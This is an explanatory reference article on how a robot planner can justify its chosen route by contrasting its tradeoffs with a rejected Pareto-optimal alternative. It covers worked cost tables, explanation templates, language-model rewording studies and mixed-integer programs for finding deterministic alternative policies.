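# Explaining a robot's plan by comparing its tradeoffs with those of a rejected alternative

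## The question, and an example with five routes

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing a machine's actions before it carries them out. A delivery robot in an office building plans its route this way. It usually has several things to keep low, such as the length of the trip, the risk of bumping into furniture and the disturbance to people at their desks, and a route that does well on one of them often does badly on another. The planner, the program that computes the route, has to balance these goals, and the person who sent the robot may want to know why it chose this balance. One kind of answer compares the chosen route with another the robot could have taken, and states what each gains and loses. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) of Carnegie Mellon University worked out how a planner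 can produce such answers by itself. The example below borrows their setting, a robot that crosses a building with public, semi-private and private areas.

### Five routes and what they cost

An *objective* is something the planner tries to keep low; Sukkerd and colleagues call it a "quality attribute". The robot here has three objectives: travel time in seconds, the expected number of collisions, and intrusiveness in points. An expected number of 0.20 means about twenty collisions in a hundred trips along the same route. A route gets 1 intrusiveness point for each semi-private area it passes through and 3 for each private one.

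Seconds, collisions and points cannot be added together until something converts them into a common unit. A *weight* does this. It is the cost that the planner assigns to one unit of an objective, and this robot's weights are $1 a second, $200 a collision and $20 a point. (Nobody pays these dollars. They only put the three objectives on one scale.) The planner multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, and this weighted sum is the total cost of the route:

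total cost = $1 × seconds + $200 × expected collisions + $20 × intrusion points

*Five routes to the same goal. Constructed for this reference; the figures come from no experiment.*

| Route | Travel time (seconds) | Expected collisions | Intrusion points | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0.20 | 3 | 300 + 40 + 60 = $400 |
| B | 240 | 0.40 | 6 | 240 + 80 + 120 = $440 |
| C | 400 | 0.05 | 3 | 400 + 10 + 60 = $470 |
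| D | 390 | 0.20 | 1 | 390 + 40 + 20 = $450 |
| E | 275 | 0.25 | 4 | 275 + 50 + 80 = $405 |

The *chosen plan* is the one with the lowest total cost, so the robot takes A. It beats E by only $5, and a modest change in the weights would reverse the order. At $14 a point instead of $20, E would cost $381 and A $382. Similarly, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) warn in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* that small changes in the weights can produce drastically different behaviour in reinforcement learning, where a program learns its behaviour from rewards.

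A person supplies the planner's weights, or a program estimates them from what people seem to want. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) accordingly treats the rule that combines the objectives as part of the problem definition. Someone who would weigh the objectives differently therefore has a different problem in mind from the one the planner solved, and the disagreement does not show that the planner made a mistake.

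### What the values of one route leave out

Suppose the robot announces only route A and its three values: 300 seconds, 0.20 expected collisions and 3 intrusion points. The user agrees with the robot on time and collisions, but she cares about quiet and would put $50 on each intrusion point, so A costs her $490. Whether she should accept it depends on the other routes in the table. Route D costs her $480 and is her best choice. If building work had closed D, her best choice would be A, ahead of E at $525. The announcement would be the same in both cases, so she can calculate what A costs her but can't tell whether to accept it.

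She could check all five routes on a page, but a real building has too many for that. Ten junctions with two onward paths at each could give 1,024 routes, even before counting the robot's choice of speed in each corridor. Sukkerd and colleagues add that users find it hard to trace each action's long-term consequences and to notice how the objectives interact.

The objective values also leave out some details of what the robot does. Three intrusion points may come from one private office or from three semi-private rooms, and the people in those rooms would not regard the two as the same. Mone and colleagues built a set of diagnostic tools because plans can differ in behaviour in ways that their objective values do not show.

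### From routes to policies

A line on a map is enough to describe a plan if nothing unexpected happens. When outcomes are uncertain, researchers usually state the problem as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has four parts. For the robot in the 2020 paper, the states include details such as its location and speed setting. The actions are driving to a neighbouring location and switching between full and half speed. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action. For example, the robot's chance of a collision when driving at full speed among obstacles depends on how dense they are. The costs assign a number to each action in each state.

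A plan in an MDP takes the form of a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each state. Each row of the table stands for one policy, including its choice of speeds. To find the expected collisions of a policy π from a state *s*, the planner uses a recursion, and it does the same for every other objective *i*:

J<sub>i</sub>(s) = q<sub>i</sub>(s, π(s)) + Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s′ | s, π(s)) · J<sub>i</sub>(s′)

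The first term, q<sub>i</sub>, is the amount the next action is expected to add. The second is the expected remaining amount, averaged over the states the robot might reach according to their probabilities P. Route A's 0.20 might come from two cluttered corridors that contribute 0.10 each. Because averaging is linear, the planner can apply the weights at every step or to the totals at the end and get the same $400.

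### No route beats another outright

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) and most of the field use this definition. A policy that no other policy dominates is *Pareto-optimal*.

None of the five routes dominates another. B is the fastest, C has the fewest expected collisions and D is the least intrusive, so no route dominates any of these three. Only B is faster than E, but B has more expected collisions. Only B and E are faster than A, but both have more expected collisions.

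The check was unnecessary for the chosen plan, A. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the general argument. If a route dominated A, it would be no worse than A on any objective and better on at least one, so its total cost would be lower because every weight is positive. But A has the lowest total cost, so no such route exists. The argument holds for any way of combining the objectives in which lowering one, with the others unchanged, always lowers the total.

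A dominated route makes a poor comparison. A sixth route with 310 seconds, 0.25 collisions and 4 points would be worse than A on all three counts. Anyone would reject it, so its rejection wouldn't show how the robot balances time against quiet. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore compare the chosen plan only with Pareto-optimal alternatives, which the planner finds by solving a modified version of the original problem.

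### Why this rather than that

The comparison answers a *contrastive question*, one of the form "why A rather than B?". A is the *fact*, or what happened, and B is the *foil*, or what it is compared with. Philosophers of science studied such questions well before planning researchers did, and Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) is among the early works. Peter Lipton began his essay *Contrastive Explanation* from the view that to explain something is to give its cause. But everything has many causes, and most of them explain nothing to the person who asks. A cause that is a good explanation for one foil can be useless for another. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton took the case of a famine in India. The drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, but it does not explain why India starved rather than another country with the same drought. The lack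 of food reserves may explain that.

Lipton proposed that a contrastive explanation should cite a cause in the history of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. This also makes the question easier to answer, because the answer can leave out everything the fact and foil share. His example is a car that belches black smoke. Many causes of the smoke also make the engine run, and a repairer who removed one of those might only stop the car. Explaining why the car smokes rather than running normally identifies the fault.

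Reasons for acting also depend on the alternative. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism*, a host has vegetarian guests. Their diet is a reason to make vegetable lasagna rather than roast duck, but not rather than mushroom risotto. In the table, the risk of collision is a reason to take A rather than B. It is not a reason to take A rather than D, which has the same risk, and it is a reason against taking A rather than C.

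People often leave the foil out. Miller (2017) gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that introduced many AI researchers to this literature. The questioner may want to know why she didn't leave the door closed, why she didn't open the window instead, or why she didn't let Michael open the door. "Because she was hot" answers the first question, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. According to Miller, Van Bouwel and Weber don't think every why-question has an implied foil. They hold that some people are simply curious how a fact came about and want the whole chain of causes.

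When a question leaves its foil unstated, listeners seem to find it by considering what else could have happened. In *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, Besch and Gerstenberg gave 200 people fifteen short scenes. One group picked the contrast that a questioner had in mind. The other groups picked what could happen next, what was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Choices of what could have happened instead matched the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. The scenes were about everyday actions like opening a window rather than robot routes, but the results suggest that someone who asks only "why this route?" usually has in mind a route that, having seen A, she thinks the robot could have taken instead.

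If that route is B, the robot's answer, in the form that Sukkerd and colleagues designed, would run as follows:

> I could save 60 seconds by taking route B instead, but that would raise the expected number of collisions by 0.20 and add 3 intrusion points. I decided against it because the time saved is not worth the extra collisions and intrusion.

The robot says "not worth" without stating the sum behind it. Route B would save $60 of time but add $40 of collisions and $60 of intrusion, which leaves it $40 worse. Lipton left open what an explanation needs when fact and foil differ in several ways, with some differences favoring the fact and others the foil. That is the case here, and the weights determine which route is better.

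Miller distinguishes an explanation from a *justification*, which shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. The robot's answer is a justification in that it leaves out how the planner searched through the possible routes. But the planner does choose the plan with the lowest total cost, and the answer reports the differences that made A's total lower than B's, though not how heavily each was weighted. The answer is therefore more than a story made up afterwards to make A look good.

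### How the idea reached planning

The usual starting point in planning research is "Explainable Planning", which Fox, Long and Magazzeni presented in 2017 at a workshop of the AI conference IJCAI. It lists six questions that a planner should be able to answer, and Magazzeni (2019) repeats them in *Model-Based Reasoning for Explainable AI Planning as a Service*. Two of them are why the planner did not do something else that the user would have done, and why its proposal is more efficient, safer or cheaper than that alternative. The others concern single actions, impossible actions and the need to replan. Magazzeni describes one answer to the question about doing something else as quick and useless: the heuristic, the estimate that guides the planner's search, was better for the choice it made. A meaningful answer would show that the user's alternative leads to no valid plan, or to one that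 is no better.

Calling one plan "no better" than another requires a measure. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2018) were the first to build the answer around several competing objectives. Their May 2018 paper, *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning*, presented a way of writing down a planning problem that makes explanations easier to generate, and an algorithm for "contrastive justification". They demonstrated it on a mobile robot. Later that year, in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018) described a system that lets a user put a different action into a plan and compare the results. They noted that one plan may be longer but cheaper than another, so which is better depends on the relative values of time and money. The paper that Sukkerd and colleagues gave in August 2020 at RO-MAN, a conference on human-robot interaction,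 added a full method for computing the alternatives and a first test with users.

Researchers also kept studying alternatives that users name themselves. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, start from the observation that people want an explanation when a plan does not match what they expected. Contrastive answers are still far from standard in robots. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, place "Why did I do this instead of that?" on the highest of three levels of causal reasoning, where a robot must consider what it did not do. They put three of the nine approaches they compare on that level. The other six explain what the robot is doing, how or why, without considering what it might have done instead.

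### Judging the plan, understanding the weights, correcting them

A person who hears why the robot rejected B may want to use the explanation for several purposes, and succeeding at one does not mean they will succeed at the others.

She may want to judge whether A is the best available route by her own preferences, which was the task in Sukkerd and colleagues' user study. An accurate explanation can still lead her to the wrong answer. The person who values avoiding an intrusion point at $50 hears the comparison with B, agrees that saving a minute is not worth it, and may conclude that A suits her. Only a comparison with D would show her that she could avoid 2 intrusion points, worth $100 to her, by accepting 90 more seconds, worth $90.

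She may instead want to understand the robot's weights, which determine how much delay it accepts to avoid a collision or to stay out of a private office. She doesn't need them to judge the plan, because with the whole table and her own weights she would find D. She could also know the robot's weights and still not know that D exists. The robot's rejection of B gives her only a rough idea of its weights, since many other sets of weights would also lead it to reject B.

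Or she may want to correct the weights. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) includes correcting erroneous or sub-optimal actions among the aims of this research, and "What would be the consequences of changing my priorities?" among the questions an explanation should answer. Sending the robot along D once fixes only that trip. If she raises the weight on intrusion from $20 to $50, the robot chooses D without being told to, but its routes also change on other days and for other people in the building, some of whom may be in a hurry. Sukkerd and colleagues regard some mismatch between a robot's weights and its user's preferences as inevitable, because preferences change with time and context and the methods for learning them have limits. Their explanations can help a user notice the mismatch but do not change the weights.

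## Describing the objectives and wording the comparison

To find the lowest-cost route, a planner needs only one number for each action in each state. A designer could type those numbers in directly, with no record of what they represent. The robot would still choose route A at $400, but it could not report that $60 of this came from intrusion. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore ask the designer to write the planning problem in an "explainable" representation, which keeps the objectives separate and ties each one to things a person would recognise.

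### What the designer specifies

The description starts by giving each state variable and action a type, and each type has attributes. In the 2020 robot example, a state variable of type Location has an ID and an area, which is public, semi-private or private. An action of type MoveTo has a distance and an obstacle density (none, sparse or dense). The objectives depend on these attributes. Distance affects travel time, obstacle density affects the risk of collision, and the area determines how intrusive the robot is.

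For each objective *i*, the designer then writes a function q<sub>i</sub>(s, a), which gives the expected amount that action *a* adds to that objective in state *s*. In the five-route example, the function for intrusiveness returns the points for the type of area the robot enters. Because the functions refer to attributes rather than particular rooms, the designer writes each one once for the whole building.

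With k<sub>i</sub> for the weight of each objective, the cost of one step is:

C(s, a) = Σ<sub>i</sub> k<sub>i</sub> · q<sub>i</sub>(s, a)

A 20-second drive along a clear corridor into a private office would cost this robot $20 for the time, nothing for collisions and $60 for the intrusion, for a total of $80.

For the expected total of one objective over a whole policy, the planner can use the recursion given earlier or an equivalent sum:

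J<sub>i</sub>(π) = Σ<sub>s</sub> Σ<sub>a</sub> x<sub>π</sub>(s, a) · q<sub>i</sub>(s, a)

Here x<sub>π</sub>(s, a) is the expected number of times the robot takes action *a* in state *s* when it follows policy π. If nothing unexpected can happen, x is 1 for each step on the route and 0 for all others. If a blocked corridor sends the robot through a private office on three trips in ten, x is 0.3 for that step, which adds 0.9 intrusion points to the total. The weighted cost of the policy is Σ<sub>i</sub> k<sub>i</sub> · J<sub>i</sub>(π), or $440 for route B. Sukkerd and colleagues use the long-run average per step for robots that never reach a final goal, such as one that patrols a building, because their totals would grow without limit.

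The designer also supplies a vocabulary, which links each objective in the model to the words people in that setting use for it. In Garlan's slides, a program called the explanation generator produces text from the vocabulary, a set of sentence templates, the chosen plan, the alternatives, and each plan's value on every objective. The planner has already computed these values, so the generator only copies them into place.

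### Three kinds of objective

Sukkerd and colleagues distinguish objectives by how people measure them, because a form of words that suits one can be useless for another.

*How the robot would report route B, following the wording in the 2020 paper.*

| Kind of objective | Example | What the planner adds up | What the robot reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of events | Collisions | Expected occurrences of something bad | The expected number of collisions is 0.40 |
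| Standard measurement | Travel time | A quantity with an established unit | The expected travel time is 4 minutes |
| Non-standard measurement | Intrusiveness | Penalty points that the designer assigned | The robot is expected to be very intrusive at 2 locations |

Designers use a non-standard measurement when a property has no accepted scale or they cannot obtain the proper measurement. The points work well enough for planning, but a listener can't tell whether 6 intrusion points is a lot or which kinds of room they stand for. Sukkerd and colleagues also argue that an expected sum of such points has no well-defined meaning. Their robot instead reports how often it is expected to be "not intrusive", "somewhat intrusive" and "very intrusive". If route B goes through two private offices, the robot reports that it will be very intrusive at two locations. A listener can picture this and ask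 whose offices they are.

The planner still uses the points, but the wording hides the scale behind them. Suppose route A's 3 points come from three semi-private rooms. Route B then disturbs fewer places than A and counts as more intrusive only because the designer set a private office at 3 points. If a private office scored less than 1.5 points, B would be the less intrusive route. Someone who hears "very intrusive at two locations" learns what the robot would do there but not how the designer scored it.

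### The sentence, slot by slot

The robot first states its objectives and the values of its chosen plan. It then compares the plan with an alternative, using a template with five slots. Filled in for A against B, with the slots numbered, the template gives:

> I could arrive 60 seconds sooner (1) by taking route B (2). However, this would add 0.20 expected collisions, and I would be very intrusive at two locations rather than somewhat intrusive at three (3). I decided against it because the shorter travel time (4) is not worth the extra collisions and intrusiveness (5).

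Slot 1 lists the gains, which are all the objectives on which the alternative does better, with the amount for each. Slot 2 identifies the alternative, which the robot draws on a map because Sukkerd and colleagues leave aside the general problem of summarising a policy. Slot 3 lists the losses, also with amounts, and slots 4 and 5 repeat the gains and losses without numbers. The explanation omits any objective on which the two plans are equal, so a comparison of A with D would not mention collisions.

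When an objective does not conflict with any other, the robot reports that its plan already has the best possible value for that objective. In the table of five routes, A is not the best on any objective. But if building work closed D, no remaining route would have fewer than A's 3 intrusion points, and the robot could tell the user that no available route is less intrusive.

Garlan's slides apply the template to two routes with the same times and collision figures as A and B, but they give the alternative's new values, 4 minutes and 0.4 expected collisions, instead of the differences used in the version above. A listener who hears only "0.20 more" can't tell that the risk has doubled, while one who hears "0.4" has to remember the earlier figure and subtract to find the increase.

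The first three slots describe the two routes, and any robot in the building could fill them in the same way. The last clause adds this robot's judgment. The user learns from it that the planner considered B, could have chosen it, and rejected it because of what would be lost. Without the clause, she might think the planner had overlooked B.

The clause leaves out how much each loss counted. Two other robots might also value a second at $1, but the first puts $10 on a collision and $30 on an intrusion point, while the second puts $600 on a collision and $5 on a point. Both would choose A from the table and give the answer above about B, word for word. Yet B's extra collisions would cost the first robot $2 and the second $120, while its extra intrusion would cost the first $90 and the second $15. A user can't tell from the sentence whether the robot is mainly protecting itself or the people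 in the offices.

The missing figures would be easy to supply. Sukkerd and colleagues list each value's contribution to the overall cost among the things an explanation describes, and their planner can calculate it, but the comparison template has no place for it. Adding a sentence such as "By my weights, B would save $60 and add $100" would show the user the basis for the robot's judgment.

### Narratives from an ontology

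A template fixes in advance what the robot will mention. In *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025) wanted a method that would still work after a designer added new properties. They store facts about plans in an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of classes and relations from which a program can draw inferences. Each plan has a cost, an expected duration and a number of tasks. In their example, a person asks a robot for a drink, and the robot compares fetching tea (6 tasks, a cost of 27, 27 seconds) with fetching cola (8 tasks, a cost of 59, 59 seconds). Logical rules compare the values and record that the tea plan has a lower cost, takes less time and has fewer tasks. A final rule records one plan as better than another if it is better on every property, as the tea plan is here.

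When the properties conflict, this rule cannot rank the routes. This is true of A and B and of every other pair in the table. The rule therefore works only when there is no tradeoff, and even then a tie on one property prevents a ranking. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues point out that users of the ontology can substitute another criterion, such as one that gives cost more weight than length. That would settle the comparison of A with B, but someone would again have to choose the weights and explain them.

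Their method is more useful for deciding what to leave out. The algorithm gathers facts about both plans, deletes those that the plans share, and joins the rest into sentences with words like "while" and "which". This applies Lipton's point that a contrastive answer can omit whatever the fact and foil share. The user can choose among three levels of detail. The shortest narrative contains only direct comparisons, such as that one plan has a lower cost. The middle level adds the tasks and properties of each plan. Only the most detailed level includes numbers, such as the costs of 59 and 27. Someone who hears the shortest comparison of A and B would learn that B is faster, but not that it saves a minute.

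The researchers compared thirty pairs of plans from three planning-competition domains, using as a baseline an older algorithm that narrates each plan separately. At the most detailed level, the new algorithm cut the average number of facts from 306 to 91 and the estimated listening time from 13 minutes to a little over 4. The researchers concluded that this is still too long for a conversation and suggested that a robot start with the short version, which takes about 9 seconds. They measured length, time and readability by formula and left a user study to future work, so the results do not show whether anyone understands the plans better. The two plans in each pair also solved different problems from the same domain, whereas a person who asks about route B wants to compare two solutions to one problem.

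### Rewording by language models

The narratives are also awkward to read ("is better plan than and is cheaper plan than"), and a language model can improve the wording. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, instructed an open-weight OpenAI model to make each narrative shorter and simpler while keeping its meaning. They compared 153 pairs of plans from 18 runs of a task in which a robot and a person inspect the metal cases of computer drives. At the most detailed level, the average length fell from 1,789 words to 132. One rewritten explanation, however, ran to 941 words and scored far worse for readability than the narrative it replaced.

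To check that the meaning had survived, the researchers counted the words in each version and calculated how similar the counts were. The average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure ignores word order, so a sentence that wrongly said A takes 240 seconds and B takes 300, instead of the reverse, would score the same as the correct one. The researchers also read the explanations for major surprises in format or content, but they report no systematic check of the numbers and no user study.

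Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, compared a language-model interface with fixed templates in a study of 131 users. Participants planned a family's afternoon that was too short for all the activities, and asked the system which activities conflicted. The two groups scored about the same, averaging 20.8 and 20.5 points out of 27, but people rated the language-model version as more helpful. The language-model group could also type questions freely and pick from suggested ones, so the interfaces differed in more than wording. The study did not measure whether the model's summaries were correct.

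A language model can also adapt the text to the reader. Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, built a system that explains plans that trade cost against the probability of success. The system chooses the tone, format and level of detail from the reader's profile, earlier feedback and an estimate of the reader's attention and understanding. In a survey of 32 people, 12 of the 19 who received a detailed explanation took it for a summary, so designers and readers may disagree about what counts as detailed. Vázquez and colleagues asked people whether a revised explanation helped them understand the plan, but it is easier to make people feel that they understand a plan than to make them understand it.

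*Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) checks the content of explanations most directly. It tests an assistant that answers scientists' questions about a simulated lunar rover's planned drives. When a scientist asks what would change if the rover visited another site, the language model reruns the planner with that site included and reports the result. The model is instructed to take every factual claim from a tool's output or from the question. On a bank of 115 questions, the assistant's answers scored 90.9% for faithfulness to the planner and the mission documents. The score fell to 72.6% when the model could run the planner but not look anything up, and to 26.7% when it had only the question.

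A second language model scored the answers, and its verdicts matched the researchers' on 87.8% of a hand-labelled sample of 50. When the two models swapped roles, the new judge's verdicts matched the researchers' only half the time, no better than chance, so the swapped pair's lower faithfulness score of 65.3% is hard to interpret.

An assistant that replans with the wrong start time can report every resulting number accurately and still not answer the user's question, so even a perfect score would not rule out this kind of error. The assistant called all the expected tools with the expected settings for only 46.8% of the questions, although Ho and colleagues note that other tools can sometimes lead to the right answer.

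Two of the assistant's mistakes matter especially for comparisons of tradeoffs. Asked how much time the plan left under its 24-hour limit, one model gave the correct total but added that a particular segment contributed 1.4 hours, a number that no tool had produced. The other mistake was about how the planner picks candidate drilling sites, which it does by a weighted sum of their expected scientific value and the uncertainty about that value. When the researchers asked in several ways how the planner balances ice concentration against uncertainty, the assistant sometimes gave the right formula and sometimes claimed that uncertainty only breaks ties. A scientist who believed the second answer would think that no amount of uncertainty could make up for a slightly lower value. According to Ho and colleagues, the unfaithful answers concerned things that the planner does but the documents do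 not describe. A language model therefore needs the designer's written description at least as much as a template does.

### How an accurate comparison can mislead

A comparison with accurate numbers can still mislead, most simply by omitting an objective. Suppose route A passes a public hallway where people are recording music, but the model has no objective for noise. The user hears only about time, collisions and intrusiveness, and may assume that the robot considered noise and found no difference. The template cannot reveal this gap because it uses only the model's objectives, but diagnostics like those of Mone and colleagues, which identify plans that behave differently despite similar objective values, could alert a designer to it.

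Unclear units and labels can also confuse readers. In one rewritten explanation from the drive-inspection study, a plan "takes 28.20 time units" and "costs 0", while the other plan costs 3. The narrative had given the duration without a unit, and the model added "time units", which is uninformative. "Cost" meant the number of times the robot was unsure of its own inspection and left a case for the person to check, but a reader would more likely think of money or energy. One of Garlan's slides gives a "probability of collision" and another gives an expected number of collisions, which is a different quantity. An expected number of 0.40 could mean one collision on each of 40 trips in a hundred, or two collisions on each of 20.

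Some of the competition plans had more than 50 actions. When a narrative covers every difference between two plans of that length, the few differences that decided the choice are hard to find. Restricting the narrative to the properties of the plans cut the drinks example from 15 facts to 7. The 2020 template compares plans only on their objectives, which keeps the list of differences short when there are few objectives.

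A designer with many objectives may want to drop some of the losses as well, and a language model told to be brief may drop them too. That can make the robot's reason false. Route B saves a minute, which the robot values at $60. If the robot mentions only the extra collisions, it claims that a $40 loss outweighs this saving. If it mentions only the extra intrusion, the loss is $60, which equals the saving and gives no reason to reject B. The robot rejected B because the two losses together exceed the saving, so the explanation has to include both.

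## Choosing alternatives when the robot picks them

When a person asks only "why this route?", the robot has to choose what to compare it with. Sukkerd and colleagues' planner looks for at most one alternative per objective: a route faster than A, one with fewer expected collisions, and one that is less intrusive. Since A is Pareto-optimal, any route a user could prefer on these objectives must beat it on at least one of them, so at least one search could find it. But each search returns only one route, so it may miss the one the user would have preferred.

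### One search for each objective

An *improving alternative* is a Pareto-optimal plan that does better than the chosen plan on one named objective. To find one for objective *i*, the planner goes through four steps:

1. It takes the chosen plan's value on the objective, D<sub>i</sub>, and subtracts a minimum improvement, δ<sub>i</sub>. This gives a limit, θ<sub>i</sub> = D<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>i</sub>.
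2. It replaces the objective's weight with a much smaller one and keeps the other weights as they were.
3. It finds the policy with the lowest total cost under the new weights, among policies whose expected value on objective *i* is no higher than θ<sub>i</sub>.
4. If there is such a policy, the robot describes it with the five-slot template. If no policy improves on the chosen plan's value, the robot reports that this value is already the best possible.

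Garlan calls reducing the weight a demotion of the objective. The limit already guarantees an improvement on that objective, so the search can then minimize losses on the others. If travel time kept its full weight, the search would still favor routes that are faster than the limit requires but worse in other ways.

The weight must still be above zero. As with the chosen plan, positive weights guarantee that the result is Pareto-optimal, since any route that dominated it would also meet the limit and have a lower weighted total. If the weight on travel time were zero, two routes that differed only in speed would have the same total, and the search might return the slower one.

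Suppose the planner cuts the weight on travel time from $1 to $0.01 a second. If δ is only 1 second, the limit is 299 seconds, and routes B and E both meet it. Under the new weights B costs about $202 and E about $133, so the search returns E. If δ is 60 seconds, the limit is 240 seconds and only B meets it. The result switches from E to B at a δ of 25 seconds, the time that E saves.

The other two searches each have only one candidate, because only C has fewer expected collisions than A and only D has fewer intrusion points. The user therefore hears about C, D and either E or B.

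### Finding the alternative as a flow problem

Ordinary planning methods work out the best action one state at a time. But a limit on travel time applies to the whole trip, so whether the robot can take a slow corridor depends on what it does elsewhere. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore use a solver to find the best set of expected action counts, x(s, a), directly. The planner then derives the policy from these counts, which are called *occupation measures*.

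Not every set of numbers describes a possible trip. Schmalz and Trevizan, in *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, compare the problem to a system of pipes. One unit of flow enters at the starting state, the actions carry it from state to state, and all of it has to reach the goal. The flow out of a state and into it are:

out(s) = Σ<sub>a</sub> x(s, a)

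in(s) = Σ<sub>s′</sub> Σ<sub>a</sub> x(s′, a) · P(s | s′, a)

At the start state, out(s) − in(s) must equal 1. At every other non-goal state, out(s) must equal in(s), and the goal states together must receive 1. For example, if the robot enters a corridor on every trip and finds it blocked three times in ten, 0.7 units flow to the far end and 0.3 to the state where the robot faces the obstacle. Those 0.3 units must leave that state by some detour.

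Both the total cost and the limit are now simple sums. The limit on objective *i* becomes:

Σ<sub>s</sub> Σ<sub>a</sub> x(s, a) · q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) ≤ θ<sub>i</sub>

With only these conditions, the problem is a *linear program*, which computers solve efficiently. But the flow out of a state may split between several actions, so the robot chooses among them at random. Under a limit of 257.5 seconds, the optimal solution in the example is to choose B or E with equal probability. The average time is then exactly 257.5 seconds, although E alone takes 275 and exceeds the limit.

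To rule out such policies, the program includes a variable Δ(s, a) for each state and action, which can only be 0 or 1, and two more conditions:

Σ<sub>a</sub> Δ(s, a) ≤ 1 for every state *s*

x(s, a) / X ≤ Δ(s, a) for every state *s* and action *a*

X is a constant at least as large as any x(s, a) in the solution. When Δ(s, a) is 0, the second condition forces x(s, a) to be 0, so the robot never takes that action in that state. When Δ(s, a) is 1, the robot may take it. The sum runs over the actions available in one state, so the robot can use at most one of them. (The 2020 paper misprints this as a sum over states in one of its two programs.) *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2005) introduced this use of *mixed-integer* programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sukkerd and colleagues also give a version for robots that never reach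 a final goal. It has a second set of variables for states that the robot passes through early and never returns to.

### Why the robot should not toss a coin

A policy that always takes the same action in the same state is *deterministic*. Sukkerd and colleagues give two reasons for using only deterministic alternatives. First, a delivery robot carries out its decisions once, so an average over many random choices means little for that trip. Second, a deterministic policy is easier to describe. Most people would understand "I could take route B", but would wonder why a robot would say "I could toss a coin between B and E".

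Schmalz and Trevizan show what an average can hide. In their example, a vehicle has three ways to travel:

| Way to travel | Money | Fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

The vehicle must use at most 5 units of fuel and 5 of time on average, and should spend as little money as possible. The cheapest policy picks slow with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4. On average it costs 2.6, uses 4.2 units of fuel and takes 5 units of time. But every trip exceeds a limit, because slow takes too long and fast uses too much fuel. Many operators would rather pay 7 for medium. A deterministic policy can also exceed a limit on a particular trip if its actions have uncertain outcomes, because the limits apply only to averages.

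Finding the best deterministic policy, one that makes no random choices, is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every large problem of that kind. This is harder than finding the best policy with random choices, which takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) presents an efficient algorithm for near-optimal deterministic policies under a broad class of cost criteria, but a near-optimal policy might still be slightly dominated, which makes it less suitable for an explanation. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) speeds up the search for optimal policies, but those may involve random choices. Schmalz and Trevizan's algorithm finds deterministic policies and saves work by exploring only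 the states that look promising.

The constant X can also cause errors. If it is too small, the program may exclude the right alternative or appear to have no solution, and the robot could then say that no route is faster when one exists. If it is far too large, rounding errors can let a small amount of flow through a second action. Dolgov and Durfee computed a safe value from the largest total flow that the conditions allow. Schmalz and Trevizan point out that this can fail when a robot has to reach a goal, because if the robot can drive in a circle, it can add any amount of flow around the loop and the total has no maximum.

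A limit on travel time gives a safe value for X if every action takes time. If the shortest action takes 5 seconds and the limit is 240, the robot can expect to take at most 48 actions, so X can be 48. A limit on intrusiveness gives no such bound, since circling in a public hallway adds no points. The designer can instead divide the total cost of any policy that meets the limit by the smallest cost of any action. Schmalz and Trevizan automated this by raising X until the program finds a first solution. Their procedure never stops if there is no solution, which is a problem here because "no route is less intrusive" is an ordinary answer. Many solvers make X unnecessary by accepting a direct instruction that at most one variable in a group may be nonzero.

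### How much improvement to require

The simplest choice is a very small δ, which lets the search consider every plan that improves on the objective at all. Sukkerd and colleagues warn that the resulting plan may be too similar to the chosen one to show the tradeoff. Suppose the building had a sixth route, with 295 seconds, 0.24 expected collisions and 4 intrusion points. Its collisions and intrusion cost $128, compared with $130 for E, so with a very small δ the search would select this route instead of E. The user would learn that the robot declined to save 5 seconds in exchange for an extra intrusion point and a slightly higher collision risk, a trade that hardly anyone would have wanted it to make.

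A large δ avoids such comparisons but may require a bigger improvement than any route provides. If δ is 70 seconds, the limit is 230 seconds, and no route in the table meets it. A robot would be wrong to conclude from this that A is the fastest route, because another route is a minute faster.

Sukkerd and colleagues therefore turn the limit into a target that the alternative may miss at a price, which researchers call a *soft constraint*. A new variable, *v*, measures how far the alternative falls short of the target:

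J<sub>i</sub>(π) ≤ D<sub>i</sub>

J<sub>i</sub>(π) − v ≤ θ<sub>i</sub>, with v ≥ 0

The program adds a penalty for *v* to the cost it minimises. The first condition ensures the alternative is no worse than the chosen plan on the objective it should improve.

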